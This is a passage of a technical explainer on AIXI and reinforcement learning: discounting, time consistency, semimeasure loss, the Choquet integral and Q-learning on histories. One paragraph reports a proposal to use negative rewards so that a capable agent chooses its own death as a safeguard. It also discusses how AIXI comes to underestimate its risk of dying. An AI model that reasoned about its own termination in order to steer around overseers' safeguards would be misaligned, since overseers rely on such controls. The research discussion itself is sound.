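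Finally, evaluating the outcomes within each branch of the tree and then combining the branches must give the same result as evaluating all the outcomes together. A reward the agent has already received must also be separable from the uncertain rewards that follow. Expected values have both properties.

If all these conditions hold, the value of any policy that uses only the summary obeys a Bellman recursion. The optimal value does too, if some policy attains it and better outcomes never lower the overall value. The paper doesn't discuss AIXI, but its theorem applies once we add the extra state for ξ's missing probability, because the history serves as the summary, the return is a sum, and AIXI maximises an expectation.

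The full history always satisfies the conditions on the environment and the return, so the practical problem with those conditions is to find a shorter summary that also satisfies them. But using the full history doesn't guarantee that uncertainty can be handled in stages. Suppose an agent tosses two fair coins, gets 1 for each head, and values its prospects by the average of the worst half of the outcomes. The possible totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2, all equally likely. The worst half is 0 and 1, so the correct value is 0.5.

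The recursion works backwards through the tree. After a tail, the total will be 0 or 1, and the worst half is 0. After a head, it will be 1 or 2, and the worst half is 1. At the start, the worst half of 0 and 1 is 0, so the recursion gives 0 when the answer should be 0.5. Risk analysts call this measure conditional value at risk. According to Rosas and colleagues, changing the probabilities of the outcomes can recover a recursion for it, but the right change depends on the returns. If AIXI maximised this measure instead of the expected return, the expectimax recursion could give the wrong value even with the full history as the state.

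## Does discounting separate the two?

Hutter's original AIXI sums undiscounted rewards up to a last cycle m, whereas a textbook MDP runs forever and weights rewards by powers of γ. Either kind of agent can use either rule, however. AIXI's definition works with any discount function that keeps the sum finite, and an MDP can have a last cycle as long as the agent knows how many cycles remain.

Without a finite horizon or discounting, an agent that earns 1 in every cycle and an agent that earns 1 in every tenth cycle would both have an infinite total, so their totals would give no reason to prefer the first. Hutter explains that he kept the horizon m finite mainly because the limit for m → ∞ might not exist, not to make the best policy computable. Geometric discounting also keeps the total finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the return can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ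 = 0.99.

We can also read γ as the probability that an agent survives each cycle, with no reward after death. The agent then has probability γ² of surviving to collect a reward two cycles away, so its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. Geometric discounting is therefore equivalent to a lifetime of unknown length, averaging 1/(1 − γ) cycles.

### One recursion for every discount

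A general discount function gives each cycle k a weight γ_k ≥ 0, and the weights must have a finite sum. (With a subscript, γ_k is a weight; without one, γ is the single number in geometric discounting.) *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* divides the weighted rewards by the total weight still to come, the normaliser Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + …. The value in cycle t is then

V_t = expected (γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …) / Γ_t

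or 0 if no weight is left. The division makes V_t a weighted average of future rewards. It doesn't affect the choice of policy, since every policy has the same divisor.

A lifetime m is the special case of discounting in which cycles up to m have weight 1 and later cycles have weight 0. Γ_t is then the number of cycles left, m − t + 1, and V_t is the expected reward per remaining cycle. Multiplying V_t by Γ_t gives AIXI's original sum.

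To get a recursion, we separate the first reward from the rest. By definition, the rest has the expected value Γ_{t+1}V_{t+1}, so

V_t = expected (γ_t r_t + Γ_{t+1} V_{t+1}) / Γ_t

For AIXI, with history h at the start of cycle t, this becomes

V_ξ*(h) = max_a Σ_e ξ(e|ha) [γ_t r + Γ_{t+1} V_ξ*(hae)] / Γ_t

The discount therefore only determines how much the next reward counts against the later value:

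| Discount | Weight γ_k | Normaliser Γ_t | Share of next reward, γ_t/Γ_t | Share of later value, Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime m | 1 up to m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | 1/(m − t + 1) | (m − t)/(m − t + 1) |
| Geometric | γ^k | γ^t/(1 − γ) | 1 − γ | γ |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/t | 1/(t + 1) | t/(t + 1) |

For geometric discounting, the expression inside the expectation is (1 − γ)r + γV, which is the textbook equation multiplied by 1 − γ. For example, multiplying the factory machine's values of 25 and 20 by 0.2 gives 5 and 4, and 0.2 · 7 + 0.8(½ · 5 + ½ · 4) = 5.

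In the geometric row, neither share depends on t, and no other discount has this property. If Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t is a constant c, then γ_t = Γ_t − Γ_{t+1} also shrinks by the factor c each cycle, so the weights form a geometric sequence with ratio c.

With any other discount, the value of a state can depend on the time. If the factory closes after a fixed number of cycles and rewards are undiscounted, the owner should run a worn machine in the last cycle, for a reward of 1, since repairing it would earn nothing. With two cycles left, she should repair it, because repairing it and then running it earns 7, while running it twice earns 2. A table of values for this problem needs a row for each combination of state and time, whereas AIXI's histories already contain the time.

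### How far ahead the agent looks

Even an agent without a last cycle has a limited view of the future. Its effective horizon is the number of cycles that contain all but a small fraction ε of the remaining weight:

H_t(ε) = the smallest k for which Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t ≤ ε

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring everything beyond the effective horizon changes the value of a policy by at most ε. For geometric discounting, Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t is γ^k, which is at most ε when k is at least ln ε / ln γ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 458.2, so the effective horizon is 459 cycles.

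Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, sets ε to ½ and compares how the horizon develops as the agent ages. His formulas give these horizons:

| Discount | In cycle 10 | In cycle 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of 2,000 cycles | 996 | 501 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic | 10 | 1,000 |

The horizon affects whether an agent explores. Take the earlier choice between S, which pays 0.5, and R, which pays 1 with a prior probability of 0.4 and otherwise 0, and discount the second of the two cycles by γ:

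Q_ξ*(S) = 0.5 + 0.5γ

Q_ξ*(R) = 0.4 · (1 + γ) + 0.6 · (0 + 0.5γ) = 0.4 + 0.7γ

R is better only if γ exceeds ½. If there is no last cycle, γ only has to exceed ⅓, since what the agent learns from R stays useful for longer.

More generally, endless geometric discounting gives the same threshold for trying R as a lifetime of n = 1/(1 − γ) cycles. The threshold is a prior probability of 1/(n + 1), or 1/101 for γ = 0.99. An agent below it never tries R. This is a simple case of a known result about bandits, which Hutter cites, that for every γ below 1 the best policy under the prior can get stuck with an inferior option.

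A growing horizon can prevent this. With a prior of 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.8 always takes S. With quadratic discounting, the best plan is to take S for 15 cycles and then try R, because one bad cycle gradually comes to matter less compared with all the later rewards. (Waiting one more cycle would be equally good.)

### Plans that the agent later abandons

So far, the reward in cycle k has had the same weight γ_k no matter when the agent plans. With a moving horizon, the agent instead maximises the sum of the next h rewards in every cycle. The last cycle that counts moves forward by one each time, so the agent may abandon a plan it made earlier.

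In *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the danger with an agent that can take a prize once. The prize is worth k/(k + 1) in cycle k, so it grows from ½ to ⅔, then ¾, and so on. An agent with a moving horizon of two cycles compares taking the prize now with taking it in the next cycle. The prize is always worth more in the next cycle, so the agent waits. It makes the same comparison every cycle, so it never takes the prize and its total reward is 0.

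An agent with a lifetime m also waits, but it takes the prize in cycle m and gets m/(m + 1). With γ = 0.9, the agent takes the prize in cycle 3, and the plan looks best from every cycle up to then:

| Prize taken in | Reward | Discounted to cycle 1 | Discounted to cycle 2 | Discounted to cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | – | – |
| Cycle 2 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 | – |
| Cycle 3 | 0.750 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
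| Cycle 4 | 0.800 | 0.583 | 0.648 | 0.720 |

Lattimore and Hutter call a discount time consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best now remains best later. They prove that a discount is time consistent exactly when the agent's later weights on future rewards are its earlier weights multiplied by a constant. Changing all the weights by the same factor doesn't affect how the agent ranks plans. But if the ratio between the weights of two future cycles changes, the agent will change its preference between some reward in one cycle and some reward in the other.

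A fixed sequence γ_k always passes this test, since dividing by Γ_t only rescales the weights. A fixed lifetime and quadratic discounting are therefore consistent. The moving horizon fails the test because the weight of cycle 3 changes from 0 in cycle 1 to 1 in cycle 2.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that geometric discounting is the only consistent choice if the weights depend only on how long the agent waits for a reward. Many people seem to discount differently. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day.

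An agent that knows it is inconsistent could treat its future selves as other players in a game and choose the best reply to what they will do. In the prize example with a horizon of two, Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two stable solutions. Instead of getting nothing, the agent takes the prize either in the first odd cycle and gets ½, or in the first even cycle and gets ⅔. But the theory doesn't determine which solution the agent should follow, and Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to prefer consistent discounts.

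Inconsistency may do little damage in practice. Chess programs often search to a fixed depth, which is a moving horizon, and Lattimore and Hutter suspect that serious inconsistency is rare there because most strategic games don't have rewards like those of the growing prize. They also prove that the loss is small if the weights change little from one cycle to the next, so cutting off a consistent discount at a great enough depth is fairly harmless.

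*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) used 50 Atari games to test the effect of time-consistent discounting. Two agents both received the current time step as an input, but only one used time-consistent discount weights. The time-consistent agent achieved the higher mean return in 33 games, with three training runs per game. It also beat an agent with geometric discounting in 40 games, but that agent did not receive the time step, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discount.

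### Hutter's horizon problem

Consistency still leaves many discounts to choose from. Hutter regards the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI and looks for a horizon that would suit every task.

A fixed lifetime is correct if we know it, but how long we run an agent often depends on how well it performs. Geometric discounting doesn't need a last cycle, but it introduces a time scale of 1/(1 − γ) that is just as arbitrary, since a horizon long enough for noughts and crosses is too short for chess.

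Weights such as 1/k² avoid a fixed time scale, since the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter finds this appealing and remarks that people of age k don't usually plan more than about k years ahead. But he is uneasy about limiting the horizon from the start, and prefers the weights 2^−K(k), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. The horizon then grows faster than any computable function, but no program can compute these weights exactly.

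It might seem simplest to let m go to infinity, but Hutter warns that "immortal agents are lazy". He imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work, and that earns 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. With a lifetime of 110 days, it should work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. If it alternated between 2 days of work and 4 days off, it would earn only about 73. As the lifetime grows, the best initial period of work grows too, and in the limit the agent works for ever and earns nothing. (The laziness consists in always putting off the switch to the rewarding action.)

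AIμ, which knows the true environment, behaves in the same way, so the problem comes from the infinite lifetime rather than from AIXI's prior. Hutter leaves open whether the horizon is a central problem for any agent that plans, or only a minor detail if it is long and simple to describe.

### Average reward

Another way to compare endless futures is by the average reward per cycle, (r_1 + … + r_m)/m, as m goes to infinity. This needs no discount, but rewards in any finite period have no effect on the limit, so an agent could waste its first million cycles without lowering its average.

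In his 2006 paper, Hutter proves that this average and the normalised discounted value V_t have the same limit as t goes to infinity, whenever both limits exist. The result holds for any bounded sequence of rewards and any discount whose weights never increase, and the environment does not have to be an MDP.

The average reward and the discounted value can each converge without the other. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average approaches ½, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted value keeps switching between about 0.53 and 0.47, depending on which reward comes next. If the agent instead receives one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the average keeps swinging between ⅓ and ⅔, but the discounted value approaches ½ if the discount's horizon grows roughly with the square of the agent's age.

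Which case can occur depends on how fast the horizon grows. If it grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted limit exists whenever the average limit does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average limit exists whenever the discounted one does. Quadratic discounting meets both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does. Hutter recommends it here for this reason and because it needs no fixed time scale.

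The theorem compares two measures of the same rewards, and a policy that maximises one need not maximise the other. In the example with the growing prize, every policy has an average reward of 0 in the limit, because a single prize does not change an average over infinitely many cycles. The discounted value also tends to 0 once the prize is gone, so the limits agree. But an agent that maximises the average has no reason ever to take the prize, while an agent with γ = 0.9 takes it in cycle 3.

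## Why did AIXI's value function have two unequal definitions?

For an agent with no last cycle, Hutter originally defined AIXI's value by adding up whole returns over longer and longer percept sequences (Definition 5.30 of his 2005 book), not by the discounted recursion of the previous section. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the two definitions can make different actions optimal, because the probabilities ξ assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than one.

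### Where probability goes missing

An environment program may print some percepts and then compute for ever without printing another. Suppose that after some history and action only two programs remain, with equal weights. One prints a percept with a reward of 1, and the other never prints again. ξ then gives the reward of 1 a probability of ½ and gives every other percept a probability of 0. An assignment like this, whose total may fall short of one, is a semimeasure. The shortfall, here ½, is the semimeasure loss:

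L(ha) = 1 − Σ_e ξ(e|ha)

No algorithm can identify all such programs so that we can leave them out. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the underlying difficulty to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable predictor gave probabilities that always sum to one, and its predictions eventually became correct on every computable sequence of bits. We could run it at each step and write down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most ½. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would never become correct on it, so no such predictor exists.

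Solomonoff's method avoids this problem by admitting semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. An algorithm can list all of these, and their mixture is also one of them. Sterkenburg therefore regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity.

### Two ways to count a reward

Suppose the agent is in cycle t with history h, a policy chooses its actions, and ν is the environment. The recursive value is the Bellman form from the previous section. If we substitute it into itself repeatedly, it becomes a sum over cycles:

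V_rec(h) = (1/Γ_t) Σ_{k≥t} Σ_{e_t…e_k} γ_k r_k ν(e_t … e_k | h, a_t … a_k)

The iterative value is

V_iter(h) = (1/Γ_t) lim_{m→∞} Σ_{e_t…e_m} (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) ν(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m)

The recursive value weights each reward r_k by the probability of the percepts up to cycle k. The iterative value instead weights it by the probability of the whole percept sequence up to cycle m, as m goes to infinity, so a reward counts only to the extent that percepts are likely to keep arriving forever afterwards.

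The reward r_k has the same weight in both definitions if the probabilities of the possible continuations after cycle k sum to one. If they sum to less than one, r_k has less weight in the iterative value.

For example, let γ be 0.5, so that the next reward and the later value each have a share of ½. Action a pays 1, and then the percepts stop. Action b pays 0.25 in every cycle for ever. The recursive values are

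Q_rec(a) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5

Q_rec(b) = 0.5 · 0.25 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.25

For the iterative values, we increase m step by step:

| Last cycle m in the sum | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.219 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.25 |

For m ≥ 2, no percept sequence that begins with a is long enough to be included in the sum, so the sum omits the reward of 1. The recursive value is higher for a, while the iterative value is higher for b.

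In Leike and Hutter's version of the example, b gives a small reward once and then 0 for ever. However small that reward is, b still has the higher iterative value. An agent that uses the iterative value therefore doesn't always maximise its expected reward.

The iterative value can also make an agent change its plans. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment with a safe action that pays 1 and a risky action that pays 2 but may end the interaction before the payment arrives. They set the risk at ½. With a risk of only 0.1, and γ still 0.5, the values at the start are:

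| Plan | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Risky once, then safe | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Risky twice, then safe | 1.51 | 1.42 |
| Risky three times, then safe | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| Always risky | 1.64 | 0 |

The plan with the highest iterative value is to take the risky action twice and then play safe. But if the agent survives the first cycle and recalculates, it no longer counts the reward it already has, and the best plan is again to take the risky action twice before playing safe. The agent therefore never switches to the safe action. The policy it ends up following has an iterative value of 0, though it is the best policy by the recursive value. The discounting is geometric, which is time consistent, so the inconsistency comes from the iterative value itself.

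### What a program can approximate

Leike and Hutter leave open whether an environment can really end. They prefer the recursive value mainly because a program can approximate it more easily.

AIXI is incomputable under either definition of value, whichever universal machine we choose. If it were computable, some environment program could simulate it. This program could give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But the program would have assigned probability 1 to every percept so far, so its weight would never fall below its prior weight w. A different action would therefore have a value of at least w, which would eventually exceed the value AIXI expects from following its policy. AIXI would then have to depart from its own policy,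 which is a contradiction.

Limit computability is a weaker property. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of estimates that converges to it. We can stop the program at any time and use the latest estimate, but we don't know how close it is to the true value. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

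The probability ξ(e|ha) is limit computable because it is a ratio of two probabilities that a program can each approximate from below. The approximate ratio can still fall as well as rise, for instance from 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and then to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The recursive value is also limit computable, provided no reward is negative. Multiplying it by Γ_t and the probability of the past gives a sum of discounted rewards, each weighted by the probability of the percepts that lead to it. Estimates of this sum rise towards the correct number, because running the environment programs for longer never lowers the probabilities and looking further ahead only adds nonnegative terms.

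With the iterative value, looking further ahead can also lower the sum, as it did for action a between m = 1 and m = 2. The iterative value also depends on whether an environment program will print a percept in each future cycle. After a program has printed 1,000 percepts, we may wait indefinitely for the next one without finding out whether it will come.

Leike and Hutter compare exact policies with ε-optimal ones, whose value is always less than ε below the best. They use the idea of a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. Their results for AIXI are:

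| Value and horizon | Best policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| Iterative, fixed lifetime | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| Iterative, discounted for ever | Limit computable with a stronger oracle | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

The table's entries are upper bounds, so the actual difficulty may be lower. For the iterative value with endless discounting, however, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine and an ε for which no ε-optimal policy is limit computable, though they don't prove this for every universal machine. With a fixed lifetime, the two definitions can still favour different actions, but the table gives both the same bounds.

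Even limit computability is of limited practical use. Sterkenburg points out that to use Solomonoff's predictions, we have to decide in each round when to stop improving the estimate. If a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable and can no longer learn every computable sequence. If no program can make it, we can't carry out the method. The same problem applies to AIXI because it has to act in every cycle.

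### Why ties are hard

The best policy is harder to compute than an ε-optimal one because two actions may have exactly the same value. Suppose both are worth 0.5. Their estimates might be 0.501 and 0.499 at one stage and 0.4999 and 0.5001 at the next. Both estimates converge, but the action that looks better can keep changing. We could decide in advance to take the first action in a tie, but no finite number of estimates can show that two values are exactly equal.

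The difficulty also arises for AIμ, which knows a computable environment whose probabilities sum to one, so it does not depend on missing probability. An ε-optimal version of AIμ is computable, but Leike and Hutter show only that the exact version is limit computable.

A small tolerance ε, say 0.01, solves the problem. The agent can keep its current choice unless another action looks better by more than ε. Once the estimates have nearly settled, the choice stops changing, and the agent loses little value. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards 0 over time, so that the agent's value approaches the best possible value.

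### Death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. A policy needs a new percept before it can choose another action, so an agent that gets no percept never acts again. They identify death with the extra state that received ξ's missing probability in the Bellman equation, where the reward is always 0.

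Death is therefore worth 0, although nobody chose that number, so the agent's decisions depend on where the other rewards lie relative to 0. Adding the same constant to every reward normally has no effect on an agent's decisions, but here it can. Suppose action c gives a reward of 0.75 at every step forever, and action a gives a reward of 1 and then leads to death. Action c is worth 0.75 and action a is worth 0.5, so the agent chooses c. If we subtract 1 from every reward, c is worth −0.25 and a is worth 0, so the agent chooses a and dies.

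Martin and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that knows its environment. The agent never chooses certain immediate death if rewards can't be negative and some action has a positive value, but it chooses death whenever it can if all rewards are negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that a highly capable agent would destroy itself, but they admit that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

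AIXI has to learn about its environment, and as it survives, it comes to believe that it is safe even when it isn't. Suppose two environments give the same percepts, except that in one of them the percepts stop, meaning the agent dies, with probability ½ in each cycle. If the two start with equal weights, the weight of the dangerous one falls to ⅓ after the agent survives one cycle and to 1/1,025 after ten. The estimated probability of dying in the next cycle falls from ¼ at the start to about 0.0005 after ten cycles, even if the agent is in the dangerous environment and has been lucky. Only its own death would be evidence of the danger, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of death tends to 0 for the actions it actually takes. The estimate can stay high for actions it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff.

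*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which presents a framework for multi-agent learning, still uses the death interpretation and extends it to policies, where missing probability means that the agent fails to act. It also considers an alternative value that excludes the rewards an agent earns before its death, so the choice between the two ways of counting rewards still arises.

But it isn't clear why a program's failure to print should have anything to do with death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match the chance of dying. Sterkenburg objects that if bits can encode everything the agent might observe, they could also encode the end of the world, which would make the missing probability unnecessary.

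### Ignorance and the Choquet integral

Wyeth and Hutter propose that we can equally well interpret the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, a program that stops printing is a hypothesis that makes no further predictions, and the percepts may continue in any way. The agent then has a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, with one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

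To evaluate a policy without choosing one of these distributions, they use an integral that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a return R that is never negative, it is

C(R) = ∫_0^∞ ν(R ≥ b) db

Here ν(R ≥ b) is the probability that the return reaches level b. Missing probability counts towards ν(R ≥ b) only if the return would reach b under every possible continuation. If no probability is missing, C(R) is the ordinary expected return.

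Suppose that γ is 0.5, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent receives 1 in the first cycle. With probability 0.6 it then receives 1 for ever, and the remaining 0.4 is missing. The first reward contributes 0.5 to the normalised return, and the later ones can contribute up to 0.5 more. The return is certain to reach every level up to 0.5, whatever follows. It reaches the levels between 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.6. The integral is therefore

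C(R) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.8

We can compare this with the other ways of dealing with the missing 0.4:

| Treatment of the missing 0.4 | Value |
|---|---|
| Iterative value: drop the first reward too | 0.6 · 1 = 0.6 |
| Recursive value: keep the first reward and add nothing | 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Choquet integral: assume the worst continuation | 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Rescale the probabilities to sum to one | 1 |

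The third row uses a known theorem that Wyeth and Hutter apply to AIXI. For semimeasures of this kind, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected return among the distributions in the agent's set. The last row follows a proposal by Solomonoff, which in effect excludes programs that make no prediction.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted return equals the recursive value if there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and one of them is 0. The worst continuation then gives reward 0 at every step, as death does. They call the agreement almost coincidental, and it does depend on 0 being a possible reward. If the lowest possible reward in the example were 0.2, the worst continuation would add 0.4 · 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.04, so the Choquet integral would be 0.84, while the recursive value would remain 0.8.

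The interpretations also differ when we shift the rewards. With 0 as the lowest reward, c is worth 0.75 and a is worth 0.5 under either interpretation. After we subtract 1 from every reward, the worst continuation pays −1 forever. Under the Choquet integral, action a is then worth 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · (−1) = −0.5, and c is worth −0.25. The agent still prefers c, because the shift lowers the reward of the worst continuation after a by the same amount as every other reward.

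### Utilities other than summed reward

An agent may care about something other than a sum of rewards, such as whether a particular event ever appears in its history. A utility function u describes its aims by assigning a number to each history. On the death interpretation, we must also assign utilities to histories that break off. On the ignorance interpretation, we only need utilities for infinite histories, because when a history breaks off, the Choquet integral uses the utility of its worst continuation.

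In both cases, Wyeth and Hutter require u to be continuous, which means that events in the distant future can make only a vanishing difference to it. Discounted returns are continuous. Without continuity, there may be no best policy, as with the growing prize when rewards are undiscounted and there is no last cycle.

If a program can also approximate u from below, then the best Choquet value at the start can be approximated from below too, which is a stronger property than limit computability. The expected utility under the death interpretation can lack this property if rewards may be negative, because a longer computation may show that a program keeps printing, so the agent would live to receive more negative rewards. For AIXI the gain is small, because Leike and Hutter's result on ε-optimal policies needs only limit computability.

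The Choquet integral can't express every attitude to death. It always values an early death and the worst life that could follow equally, but an agent with negative rewards may value the death more. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a better-founded way to rescale the probabilities.

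## How does Q-learning differ from AIXI in what it learns and how it explores?

The computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989 as a way to estimate Q* without a model of the environment. The agent keeps a table with one entry q(s,a) for each state and action. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it corrects that one entry:

new q(s,a) = q(s,a) + α [r + γ max_a′ q(s′,a′) − q(s,a)]

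The sum r + γ max_a′ q(s′,a′) is a new sample of the action's value. The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards that sample.

### Updating a stored number

Take the factory machine again, with γ = 0.8. All entries start at 0, and α is 0.5. The first three steps might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Sample | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent runs a good machine, earns 7, and the machine wears out | 7 + 0.8 · 0 = 7 | q(good, run) = 3.5 |
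| 2 | The agent repairs the worn machine and earns 0 | 0 + 0.8 · 3.5 = 2.8 | q(worn, repair) = 1.4 |
| 3 | The agent runs the good machine, earns 7, and the machine stays good | 7 + 0.8 · 3.5 = 9.8 | q(good, run) = 6.65 |

The table's entries are still far from the correct values, which are 25 for running a good machine and 20 for repairing a worn one. The repair in step 2 earned no reward, but its entry rose because the sample includes the entry for running a good machine. Updates like this spread the effect of a reward backwards from state to state.

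An agent that knew the probabilities could use an expectation instead of a sample. In step 3 it would compute 7 + 0.8(½ · 3.5 + ½ · 1.4) = 8.96. The sample was 9.8 because the machine stayed good. If the machine had worn out, the sample would have been 7 + 0.8 · 1.4 = 8.12. The two samples average 8.96, so sampling adds noise but is right on average, given the current table.

AIXI also computes an expectation, using ξ for the probabilities. But it stores no action values, so in every cycle it must compute all the later values from the recursion, whereas Q-learning looks them up. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the general trade-off, which is that model-based methods tend to need less data but more computation than model-free methods.

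Watkins and Peter Dayan published a proof in 1992 that the entries converge to Q* with probability 1. The result holds when the environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each entry must also sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. Setting α = 1/n at the nth visit meets both requirements.

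If the step size α stayed at 0.5, the entries would never settle. Even with a correct table, the next sample for running a good machine would be 27 or 23, and the entry would jump from 25 to 26 or 24. If α shrank too fast, for instance as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the starting value would always keep about 29% of the weight.

The agent must keep trying every action because it may otherwise never correct a wrong entry. Suppose it always takes the action with the highest entry and runs the machine if there is a tie. The first time it runs a worn machine, it earns 1, which raises that entry above 0. The entry for repairing is still 0, so the agent never repairs the machine. It earns 1 per cycle for ever, and the entry for running approaches 5. The entry for repairing stays at 0, although it should be 20.

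### Why the update fails on raw histories

The proof relies on states that recur, but a whole history never recurs within one lifetime.

Suppose the agent takes action a after history h and receives percept e with reward r. The history hae is new, so all its entries are still 0. The sample is therefore r + γ · 0 = r, and q(h,a) becomes αr. The agent will never be at h again, so it never uses this updated value or revises it in light of later rewards. At each new history, the entries for all available actions are again 0.

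A full history never repeats within one life. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives this as a reason why no learning algorithm can work by counting how often each history occurs. An agent that can start over many times is an exception. With two actions, two percepts and lives of five cycles, it has to act at 341 histories, so a table of 682 entries is enough. With ten cycles the table needs 699,050 entries, and the agent has to visit each one many times.

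AIXI can learn from a history that never recurs because it assigns weights to environments, each of which predicts what follows any history. If the hypothesis that a good machine wears out with probability 0.1 gains weight, AIXI's predictions change for all future histories at once. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* emphasises that Bayesian predictions converge even if the environment is not Markovian and its rules change over time. This requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypothesis class must contain the process it is trying to predict. Suppose the machine alternates between wearing out quickly for 100 cycles and slowly for 100 cycles. A short program can describe this pattern, so ξ can learn it. A Q-table with only the states "good" and "worn" cannot represent the pattern, and if its step sizes shrink, its entries blend the two periods.

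### Grouping histories into states

We can make states recur by grouping many histories into one state. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2023) mentions two common ways to do this: keeping only a window of recent experience, or compressing the history with a recurrent neural network. The resulting states are generally not Markovian, so the 1992 proof doesn't cover them.

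Hutter asks how much information the grouping may discard. If the states happen to form an MDP, its action values and best policy are also correct for the original histories. He shows that a much weaker condition is enough. For every action, all histories in the same state need to have nearly the same Q*:

|Q*(h,a) − Q*(h′,a)| ≤ ε whenever h and h′ belong to the same state.

We can then construct a substitute MDP by averaging transition probabilities over the histories in each state, with any weights. The weights make little difference because an average of nearly equal numbers is close to all of them. Each step adds an error of at most ε, so with discounting, the substitute MDP's action values differ from the true Q* by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

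The best policy of the substitute MDP loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in the original environment. This bound can be loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 10, and ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 2.

Hutter gives an example with four observations and no choice of action. For γ = 0.9, the numbers are:

| Observation | Reward | Next observation | Value | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
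| 00 | 0.237 | 01 or 10, equally likely | 4.74 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 01 | 4.74 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.763 | 00 or 11, equally likely | 5.26 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 00 | 5.26 | 1 |

State 0 combines 00 and 10. The process stays in state 0 with probability ½ after 00 but always leaves after 10, so the states are not Markovian. The grouping is still harmless because the values within each state are equal.

Two states having the same best action is not enough to justify merging them. In another of Hutter's examples, action α is better than β in both of two states. The reward for α is 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, while the reward for β is 0 in state 0 and ½ in state 1. But α always leads to state 0, while β leads to either state with equal probability. If we merge the states and judge each action by its average reward when the agent always takes it, α averages 1/6 and β averages ¼, so the worse action looks better.

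Hutter also derives a limit on the number of states that any environment needs. If we round Q* to a grid and put histories with the same rounded values into the same state, the number of states is at most

(3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A|

where |A| is the number of actions and ε′ is the loss we are willing to accept. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 1, nine million states are enough for every environment, however complicated it is.

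Forming these groups requires Q*, but an agent that knew Q* wouldn't need them. Hutter raises this objection himself and replies that the result is useful if an algorithm can search a large set of candidate groupings that includes a good one, since it doesn't have to check whether the states are Markovian. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, had already extended Q-learning to choose a grouping as well as learn the action values. But Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, point out that Hutter's theorems don't cover how to learn the grouping, and that the results on learning it don't cover how to choose actions.

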